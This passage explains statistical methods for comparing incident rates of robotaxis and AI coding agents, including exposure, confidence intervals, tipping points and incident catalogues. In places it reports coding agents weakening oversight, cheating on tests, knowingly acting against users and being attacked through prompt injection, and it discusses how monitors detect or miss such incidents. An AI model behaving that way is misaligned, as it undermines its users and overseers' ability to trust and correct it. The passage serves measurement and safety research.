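The same judges found a large gap between the two groups of users. The groups may have used different models, set different tasks or written different instructions. A gap this size could easily make one of two identical models rank above the other if one worked mostly for SWE-chat users and the other mostly at Transluce. Zhang warns that comparisons between the study's models are unreliable because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

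Another way to find incidents is to look for users' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and counted an episode of misalignment whenever a developer corrected, rejected or overrode the agent. This method finds problems that mattered to the developer, and nobody has to guess what the developer wanted. But it misses harmful actions that the developer never noticed, so teams that check more carefully will record more misalignment.

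### OpenAI's alert counts

OpenAI has far more exposure data than any of these studies. In March 2026 it described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert. None triggered an alert at the highest level.

Dividing 1,000 alerts by "tens of millions" of runs gives only a rough rate. If the total was 20 million, there was one alert per 20,000 runs, and if it was 80 million, one per 80,000. With the lower total, the alert rate was 0.005%. The share of SWE-chat sessions with severe weakening of oversight was 1.9%, which is 380 times as high. These figures can't be used to compare the safety of OpenAI's agents and those in SWE-chat directly, because the two monitors looked for different behaviours and used different thresholds,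 and a session with many exchanges may not be the same amount of work as one of OpenAI's runs.

The number of alerts may also differ from the number of incidents, because many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and any incident the monitor missed would have produced no alert. If 700 alerts came from tests, the other 300 were real incidents, and the monitor detected 60% of real incidents, there would have been 500 incidents. If 900 alerts came from tests and the monitor detected 95% of real incidents, there would have been about 105.

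OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence about incidents that are harder to see. The deliberate tests could provide better evidence if OpenAI published how many its staff ran and how many the monitor flagged. Outsiders could then estimate the share of incidents the monitor catches, at least for incidents resembling the tests. Separating alerts from the tests from all other alerts would also give a usable count.

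Monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. If the remaining 0.1% contained a proportional number of runs, about 20,000 of every 20 million runs would be unmonitored. A few incidents among those runs would hardly change the overall rate, but they could matter when measuring rare and serious events.

### Why interruptions are not incidents

Companies can also count how often users step in, as Anthropic did in a February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

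The two trends make sense together. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so has less reason to interrupt. Someone who approves everything in advance has to watch and stop the agent when it goes wrong. Suppose the same agent attempts 20 harmful actions in 1,000 turns for each of two users:

| | New user | Experienced user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions refused in advance | 15 | 0 |
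| Interruptions | 50 | 90 |
| Harmful actions stopped by interrupting | 2 | 14 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 3 | 6 |

The experienced user interrupts 80% more often and has twice as many incidents, although the agent behaves identically. In both columns, most interruptions are unrelated to harm. For example, a user may want to add information or have changed their mind.

With different numbers, more interruptions could occur alongside fewer incidents, because a vigilant user stops more of the harmful actions. An interruption rate therefore has the same defect as California's disengagement rate, because both depend on the supervisor's habits as well as the system's errors.

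Anthropic's figures still help in judging the safety record of a supervised system. If most of one company's customers are beginners who approve each action and most of another's use automatic approval, the companies' incident rates reflect different amounts of supervision. Publishing separate rates for the two modes would make the comparison fairer, though users may still choose automatic approval for their safer tasks.

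### Comparing the review each agent needs

An evaluator can set a reliability target and measure how much human review each agent needs to reach it, instead of comparing incident rates under whatever supervision each agent happened to get. This reverses one suggestion for clinical AI, which was to make two systems hand over the same share of cases and then compare their errors.

Suppose two agents each complete the same 1,000 tasks, and the target is to let through no more than 10 harmful results. Without review, agent A produces 40 and agent B produces 30. Assume for now that a reviewer catches every harmful result in the tasks they check.

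| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful results without review | 40 | 30 |
| Review needed if the reviewer picks tasks at random | 75% | 67% |
| Review needed if the reviewer starts with the riskiest | 20% | 50% |

With random checks, a reviewer has to look at three-quarters of A's tasks to find 30 of its 40 harmful results, and at two-thirds of B's to find 20 of its 30. B needs less review because it does less harm. But agents, or software that monitors them, can flag tasks that seem risky. In this example, the 200 of A's tasks with the highest risk scores contain 30 of its harmful results. B's scores are less informative, so the reviewer has to check 500 tasks to find 20, which means A needs less than half as much review as B even though it does more harm.

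For a company that has to pay the reviewers, comparing how much checking agents need is often more practical than comparing their raw error rates. This also makes it harder for an agent to look safe merely because people caught its mistakes, since the checking itself is measured.

The method works only if the evaluator knows how many harmful results are left in the unreviewed tasks, which requires checking at least a random sample of them. Reviewers also miss some harmful results. If they caught only 90% of those they looked at, 13 of A's harmful results would still get through after a 20% review, and A would miss the target. A heavier workload might lower the percentage they catch even further.

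Total review time depends on how long each check takes as well as on the share of tasks reviewed. If checking one of A's tasks takes 30 minutes and checking one of B's takes 5, A needs 100 hours of review and B needs about 42.

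## What can be compared without exposure figures

The incident rates discussed so far all need a count of miles, patients or tasks, but many companies publish incidents without one. An analyst can still compare the kinds of incident each system has, look for evidence of exposure in the incident reports, or find a substitute for the missing count.

### Comparing the mix of incidents

A *composition* comparison takes the incidents as given and asks what share of them belongs to each type. Exposure drops out, because a share is one count divided by another from the same record. Dividing one system's share by another's gives:

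ratio of shares = rate ratio for that type ÷ rate ratio for all incidents

Comparing the mix of crash types doesn't show whether a robotaxi fleet has a given type of crash more or less often than human drivers, because that also depends on how often each group crashes overall. Suppose left-turn crashes make up 4% of the fleet's crashes and 10% of human drivers' crashes, a ratio of 0.4. If the fleet crashes a third as often as human drivers overall, it has left-turn crashes 0.13 times as often. If it crashes three times as often, it has them 1.2 times as often.

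*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Doyeon Jang, November 2026) applied this approach to every company that reports automated-driving crashes under the Standing General Order. The federal files held 3,773 filings. Removing repeat filings, parking-lot crashes and cases where the automation was off left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. The human-driver crashes came from a national sample of police reports that ends in 2024, so the comparison used only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024.

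A language model read each company's description and assigned a crash type. Because companies must report crashes that few drivers would, Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared both among crashes above a severity floor and among crashes that a reasonable person would report. Two differences met both conditions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

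The single-vehicle result is more reliable than the result for turns across a path. The model's crash types matched the files' coded fields only 74% of the time, but it applied the single-vehicle label too often, which would have weakened the finding. The files have no field that identifies turns across a path, so Jang instead counted every crash with another motor vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio then rose to between 0.57 and 0.76. It rose to 1.24 after the human crashes were reweighted to match the driverless cars' conditions, so the apparent advantage may depend on how the model classified the descriptions.

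### Using rear-end crashes as a sample of traffic

*Quasi-induced exposure* extracts a rough measure of exposure from the crashes themselves. A driver hit from behind has usually done little except be on the road, so the struck vehicles are treated as a sample of traffic. The calculation is:

striking ratio = times a group hits others from behind ÷ times others hit it from behind

If a fleet's cars rear-end 6 vehicles and other drivers rear-end the fleet's cars 50 times, the ratio of the first count to the second is 0.12. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is about 1, because a rear-end crash between two of them has one striking driver and one struck driver.

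Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23) for driverless cars in rear-end crashes above the severity floor, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. Other definitions of a reportable crash gave ratios from 0.077 to 0.150. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so the estimate for the smaller companies is much less certain.

Jang used the recorded areas of damage to determine which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, they showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The language model classified it that way in only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the wording of the companies' own descriptions.

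The key assumption is that both groups are hit from behind equally often per mile, which has been badly wrong for automated cars in the past. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that other drivers hit California's automated test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. If the test cars had rear-ended others as often as people did, their ratio of striking to struck crashes would have been 0.21 (3.6 ÷ 17.2), making them look almost five times as safe as human drivers. Location explained part of the gap, but the human rate was still only 7.6 in business and industrial areas.

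Jang looked for signs of this bias and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is only weak evidence against it, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

Mileage data, where available, provide a better check. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Quasi-induced exposure would give a rate ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60, or 0.15, when the true ratio is 0.09. The assumption failed here too, but this time it made the automated cars look worse, so the conclusion that they seldom rear-end anyone still holds.

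A comparison between two automated fleets has less room for error, because the difference between them may be small. If both rear-end other vehicles equally often, but one stops so awkwardly that other drivers rear-end it twice as often, its ratio of striking to being struck will be half the other's, and it will look twice as safe.

### Three distortions in the federal crash files

Companies code driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who counts only "None" as driverless gets 456 incidents in Jang's comparison window, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, with 121 from other companies. A study using the narrower definition would therefore be almost entirely about Waymo, even if it were presented as a study of the industry.

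Towing distorts comparisons of severity because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself. Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the automated car was usually stationary. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, crashes while reversing looked 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes looked 2.2 times as common. Counting only tows of the other vehicle removed every reversing crash from the severe group and reduced the sideswipe ratio to 0.34.

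Empty cars also make driverless crashes look milder.

| Group | Crashes with any injury |
| --- | --- |
| Driverless cars, all | 28.1% |
| Driverless cars, empty | 13.8% |
| Driverless cars, occupied | 43.8% |
| Human-driven cars | 65.6% |

The gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars is 37.5 percentage points overall but 21.8 points when the driverless car has someone in it. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference. The adjustment isn't perfect, because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different hours from empty cars.

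### Substitutes for the missing exposure

When a company publishes only part of its exposure, analysts often estimate the rest. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. It divides those miles among the cities in proportion to each one's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. According to Waymo's later totals, Phoenix had about 26% of the four cities' new miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 40% in the estimate, and Austin had 11%, compared with 6%.

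| City | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles, older shares | Crashes per million miles, early-2026 shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

Austin's rate is three and a half times Phoenix's with the older shares, but only 25% higher with the newer ones. The true figures probably lie between the two columns. A reader who saw only the first column could easily conclude that the cars had a serious problem in Austin.

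Other substitutes are much further from the quantity they replace. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods that health agencies use when disease counts are incomplete. It takes 75 automated-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, and uses test miles in California as the exposure. The monthly count was almost flat between December 2020 and November 2024, but the adjusted rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would add up to about 1.1 over the four years.

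That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the incident counts. The data are compatible with that explanation, but also with a constant rate.

The incident count is a bigger problem than the mileage, because dividing by the right number of miles can't correct a count that barely tracks the number of crashes. Companies testing in California had to report every collision to the state, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the news-based series with a nearly complete one. The news-based database gained between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase,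 such as "rapid expansion", the two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Nobody has a count of how often deepfake tools are used, so Abraham and colleagues used the "stars" that people give to projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. After adjusting for this total and for public interest in deepfakes, they found that incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. But people can star a tool without ever opening it, or make thousands of fakes without starring anything. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

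A substitute can also contribute less than it seems to. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often US users talked to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbots encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
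| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

They calculated the second row by multiplying the number of conversations in each month by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's published tests of ChatGPT. The conversation numbers therefore almost cancel out of the last row, and the improvement comes from OpenAI's tests, which used especially difficult conversations and covered no other company's chatbot. The exposure estimate does add that the number of harmful conversations probably rose even as each conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of that pattern at 59%. They advise against giving an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

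Combining many weak substitutes can make a trend look more reliable. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of AI incidents from news reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and another of AI use from customer numbers, computing volume and spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The fall remained large when they left out any single data series. But they also found that the ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to the number of messages its users sent fell by only about 12% between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues note that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

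### Catalogues of AI incidents

Detection and disclosure matter even more when there is no denominator at all. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The use of AI grew much faster over the same period. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the news coverage behind such databases also favours large, English-speaking companies.

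*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised catalogue that covers AI agents. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026, and separates those that harmed someone from those that only showed harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
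| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Almost 60% of the records come from the last two rows, where someone looked for a weakness and published it. A company that invites researchers to examine its agents and lets them publish the results will therefore collect more of these records than one that fixes the same flaws quietly. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main group, so the products its researchers chose to study look worse. For readers who want to rank companies, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the catalogue's public website, warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

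The mix of sources can also distort comparisons between types of agent. In the main group, 8% of records about simple assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap isn't strong evidence against autonomy, because most records about assistants are disclosures and demonstrations, while more of those about autonomous agents come from real use. When Kumar and colleagues standardised the full catalogue to the same mix of sources, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents. Some of the groups behind these percentages are tiny, so autonomy may still make a difference.

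A company's public incident total depends on how many incidents it detects and how many of those it publishes. Suppose two developers' agents each cause 100 incidents. One developer detects 80 and publishes half of them, so the public sees 40. The other detects 20 and publishes a tenth of them, so the public sees 2. The first developer appears twenty times as dangerous because it detects more of its incidents and publishes a larger share of those it detects.

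The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt-injection tests. None of those tests covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, although the registry has 92 records of such failures. Finding such gaps doesn't require exposure figures, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a test has missed something.

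*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 of them because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the remaining 2 anonymously.

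Among the cases from company documents, seven times as many involve Anthropic's agents as OpenAI's, and none involve Google's or Meta's. These counts depend partly on how much each company disclosed. METR found the public cases by searching for incidents that companies had described in enough detail, so a developer that wrote a vaguer system card would have contributed fewer. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

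Google and Meta both took part in the risk assessment for which METR first assembled the list. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participants could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, or leave without public notice, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The two anonymous cases could belong to Google, Meta or either of the other two participants, Anthropic and OpenAI.

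## How much small counts and uncertain corrections can show

Dividing an incident count by exposure gives a rate, but that rate may depend on only a few incidents. In the first section's example, System A had 2 crashes in a million miles and System B had 4. Even if those are the systems' true long-run averages, A would by chance have more crashes than B in about 15% of repeated million-mile comparisons.

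### Intervals for a count and for a ratio

The usual model for rare incidents is the *Poisson distribution*. If a system averages μ incidents over a given amount of exposure, the probability of exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a system that averages 4 crashes per million miles has a 24% chance of having 2 or fewer in any given million miles.

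An analyst has the opposite problem, because the count is known and the average isn't. The exact 95% interval contains every average that fits the count reasonably well. At its lower limit, a count of k or more would have a 2.5% chance, and at its upper limit, so would a count of k or fewer. A spreadsheet can calculate both:

lower limit = CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k) ÷ 2 (or 0 if k is 0)

upper limit = CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k + 2) ÷ 2

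| Incidents counted | 95% interval for the average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 25 | 16.2 to 36.9 |
| 64 | 49.3 to 81.7 |

The last row is the IIHS count of driverless Waymo crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Over 49.96 million miles, the rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.64.

For a rate ratio R between two systems with a and b incidents, an approximate interval is:

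R × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

The human count was about 900,000, so 1/b is almost zero and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64 crashes. The formula gives 0.32, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the result Teoh and colleagues published.

This approximation is poor for very small counts. An exact method starts from the share of all the incidents that belong to the first system:

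lowest share = BETA.INV(0.025, a, b + 1)

highest share = BETA.INV(0.975, a + 1, b)

Each limit p then converts to a rate ratio of p ÷ (1 − p) times the second system's exposure divided by the first's. For A's 2 crashes and B's 4 over equal miles, the ratio could be from 0.05 to 3.5. With ten times the data, 20 crashes against 40, the approximate formula gives a range of 0.29 to 0.86, so A is probably safer with its supervisor on board.

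The smaller of the two counts limits what a comparison can show. Waymo makes this point about its own benchmarks: once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly narrows the interval. Comparisons between two AI systems seldom have that much data for the comparator. If the comparator in the IIHS study had been a rival fleet with 5 crashes, the interval would have extended a factor of 2.5 above and below the estimate, instead of 1.3.

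Dividing a record into crash types also produces small counts. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate in the IIHS data, but this is based on only 3 crashes, and the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The finding that other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars 40% less often is also uncertain, because it is based on 13 crashes and its interval extends to 1.03, slightly above the ratio of 1 that would mean no difference.

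### Zero serious crashes in Atlanta

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo (2026) reported none. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of no such crashes would still be e^(−1.2), or 30%.

Three months later Waymo still had no serious crashes in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles, and its data hub gave the reduction in all three as 100%. The evidence behind those three figures is very unequal:

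| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes at the human rate | Chance of zero at that rate | Highest rate ratio in the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | under 0.01% | 0.4 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 1.0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 1.9 |

Waymo's cars could still have almost twice the human rate of serious crashes in Atlanta, but the record there is already convincing for less severe outcomes. Waymo had 2 crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had about 24. A count of 2 would be almost no evidence if human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes, as in the IIHS figures for Austin.

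The *rule of three* is a shortcut for clean records. If a system has no incidents in n units of exposure, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. (The exact interval uses 3.7 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) For Atlanta, the limit is 3 ÷ 8.6, or 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to lower the limit to the human rate.

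The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* quotes Waymo's federal report on an Atlanta collision in October 2026. A speeding car hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo, and two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. If the police grade those injuries as incapacitating, the crash will count under Waymo's method regardless of fault. If human drivers would have had 3 serious crashes by then, one such crash instead of none would lower Waymo's reduction from 100% to 67%. The chance that a driver crashing at the human rate would do at least as well would rise from 5% to 20%.

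*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the first discussion of the rule of three in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the researchers would have noticed only half the incidents, the rule's upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

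*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the upper limit at about 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, based on zero deaths in 7.14 million miles, but the rule of three gives 0.42 deaths per million miles, or 42 per 100 million. US drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, so the printed limit would make the cars more than twice as safe as human drivers, whereas the correct limit is roughly 40 times the human rate.

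### What today's mileage can settle

In 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. These are their results at 95% confidence:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
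| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release.

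That conclusion still holds for a new company. In practice, companies have expanded in stages, using a safe record at one stage to justify the next. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable and propose a way to limit the risk, because the early claims have a real chance of being wrong.

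The figure of 11 billion miles is also based on a modest improvement, and larger ones are much easier to detect. To show an 80% reduction in deaths with the same confidence and chance of detection, a fleet would need about 580 million miles, a twentieth as many.

The next table applies the exact interval to Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. The human figure for fatal crashes is a rough estimate based on the 4,895 involvements over 222 billion miles in the IIHS data.

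| Outcome | Waymo's expected count at the human rate | Smallest reduction the mileage could confirm | Reduction Waymo reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 6% | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 437 | 9% | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | about 26% | 95% |
| Fatal crash | about 6 | 83% | Not published separately |

The mileage is easily enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the differences in the first three rows. For fatal crashes, a count of 0 or 1 would show that Waymo's cars are safer, but a count of 2 wouldn't. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

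Ranking two safe robotaxi fleets would be much harder. Waymo had 3 serious crashes, so a rival with the same mileage would have to have at least 12 for the difference to be statistically significant. Waymo had 183 for injuries of any severity, and there a rival count of about 225 would be enough. Safer fleets have fewer crashes, so it takes more driving to tell them apart.

### Precise intervals around the wrong number

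An interval measures only how much the count could vary by chance. In the IIHS data, counting only the 25 clearly reportable crashes gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.18 for the rate ratio. Counting the 64 that were clearly or possibly reportable gives 0.25 to 0.40, and counting all 372 incidents gives 1.65 to 2.03. These intervals don't overlap, although they describe the same cars over the same miles, so the choice of which incidents to count affects the result much more than chance does.

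Four times as many miles would halve the width of each of the three intervals but leave them in roughly the same places, so they would look more authoritative while disagreeing just as much. More data also would not fix a mismatched operating domain or an unknown catch rate. Waymo's intervals leave out any error in its correction for unreported human crashes, which combines several sources and has no simple interval of its own.

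### Finding the tipping point

When an analyst doesn't know the size of a correction, a *tipping-point analysis* asks how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose again that supervised System A has 2 incidents per million miles and unsupervised System B has 4, but that this time nobody knows A's catch rate, c. A's unsupervised rate is 2 ÷ (1 − c), which exceeds 4 when c is above 0.5. In general:

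tipping point for c = 1 − (A's observed rate ÷ B's rate)

If A's drivers prevent more than half of its would-be incidents, A is the more dangerous system without its drivers. To use this result, we only need to judge whether the share they prevent is likely to be above or below half, rather than know it exactly.

Incomplete reporting can also reverse the comparison. If B's company reports every incident and A's reports only a share r, A's true supervised rate is 2 ÷ r, which exceeds 4 when r is below 0.5.

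Checking the two corrections one at a time can be misleading, because they multiply. This table gives A's unsupervised rate per million miles, to compare with B's 4:

| Share of A's incidents reported | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
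| 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A stays ahead if its drivers have a catch rate of 0.4 and its company reports every incident. It also stays ahead if the company reports only 80% of incidents and the drivers catch nothing. But a catch rate of 0.4 combined with 80% reporting puts A behind. If A's incidents went unreported as often as human drivers' injury crashes do (about a third of the time, according to IIHS), a catch rate of 0.25 would be enough to reverse the ranking.

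The tipping point is itself uncertain when the counts are small. With 20 incidents for A and 40 for B, the interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.86, so the tipping point for the catch rate c could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.71. An analyst who thinks c is about 0.9 can still conclude that A is worse on its own, but one who thinks it is about 0.5 can't tell which system is worse.

### Incidents that aren't independent

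In the Poisson model, every incident is a separate piece of evidence. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash, so this one event could add 2 to a total of serious crashes that was 3 in June.

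Tests of AI agents have a much bigger clustering problem. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without a forbidden action. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its incident rate. But if those runs were 25 repeats of each of 40 scenarios, and an agent that behaves well once in a scenario always does so, the evaluator has only 40 independent results. The upper limit for new scenarios is then 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

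Most cases fall between those extremes. A common approximation is:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 runs provide as much information as about 172 independent runs, and the limit is 1.7%. Adding scenarios usually helps more than repeating existing ones.

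### Repeated looks and new software

People keep checking safety records as new data arrive, which makes false findings more likely. If two systems are equally safe, a single test at the 95% confidence level has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. Testing after each of ten equal batches of data raises the chance of at least one such result to about 19%. Someone who stops at the first significant result will also tend to overstate the difference, because results are more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated it.

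In its March 2026 update, Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparison charts because, with limited mileage, the results were "not yet statistically significant". It added the city in June, after the results for airbag and injury crashes had become significant. If results had to be significant to be published, a city where Waymo's cars did no better than human drivers might never appear. A better rule, which Waymo describes, is to publish benchmarks in advance and evaluate an outcome once there are enough miles to detect a difference. Testing the data repeatedly can't explain the Atlanta injury result, however, since Waymo had 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 55.

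Software updates make it harder to assume that the rate is constant. Waymo pools all its driverless miles anyway, and points out that studies of automatic braking also pool several manufacturers' systems. But a pooled rate can be slow to reveal a change.

If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, an analyst would need three or four weeks of data, at the company's pace of about 4 million miles a week, to have a good chance of noticing. If it doubled only the rate of serious crashes, getting the same chance of noticing would take about four years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. Crash counts can't provide timely evidence about rare harms from a new release, so Waymo relies on simulation and other tests before each release.

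### Pooling across cities and versions

An analyst who treats each city separately gets noisy rates, while one who merges all the cities hides real differences. Insurers use a compromise called *credibility weighting*:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the overall rate

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the city's mileage, and K is the mileage at which the city's own record gets half the weight. K is larger when rates vary more within each city from one period to the next, and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ more. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this formula to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, when the overall rate was 5.59 per million miles. The published weights imply a K of about 56 million miles.

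| City | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Z | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's own record gets only 12% of the weight because the method estimates noise from how much rates vary between periods and software versions, and they vary more than a Poisson model allows. A Poisson interval based on Austin's 74 crashes, 8.0 to 12.7 per million miles, is therefore too narrow. With the newer mileage shares from the previous section, Austin's rate falls to 5.7, close to the pooled figure. Pooling would have lowered Austin's rate even if the original mileage had been correct, because it pulls every extreme rate toward the average.

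The basic formula assumes that, before seeing the data, an analyst has no reason to expect one city to be riskier than another. The paper's fuller model drops this assumption and gives more weight to data from similar cities, with similarity based on features such as street layout, population density and human crash rates. Under this model, Boston is very similar to San Francisco. The model assumes that cities that are alike for human drivers are also alike for Waymo's cars. This is doubtful, because San Francisco has a much higher injury-crash rate than Phoenix for human drivers but not for Waymo's cars.

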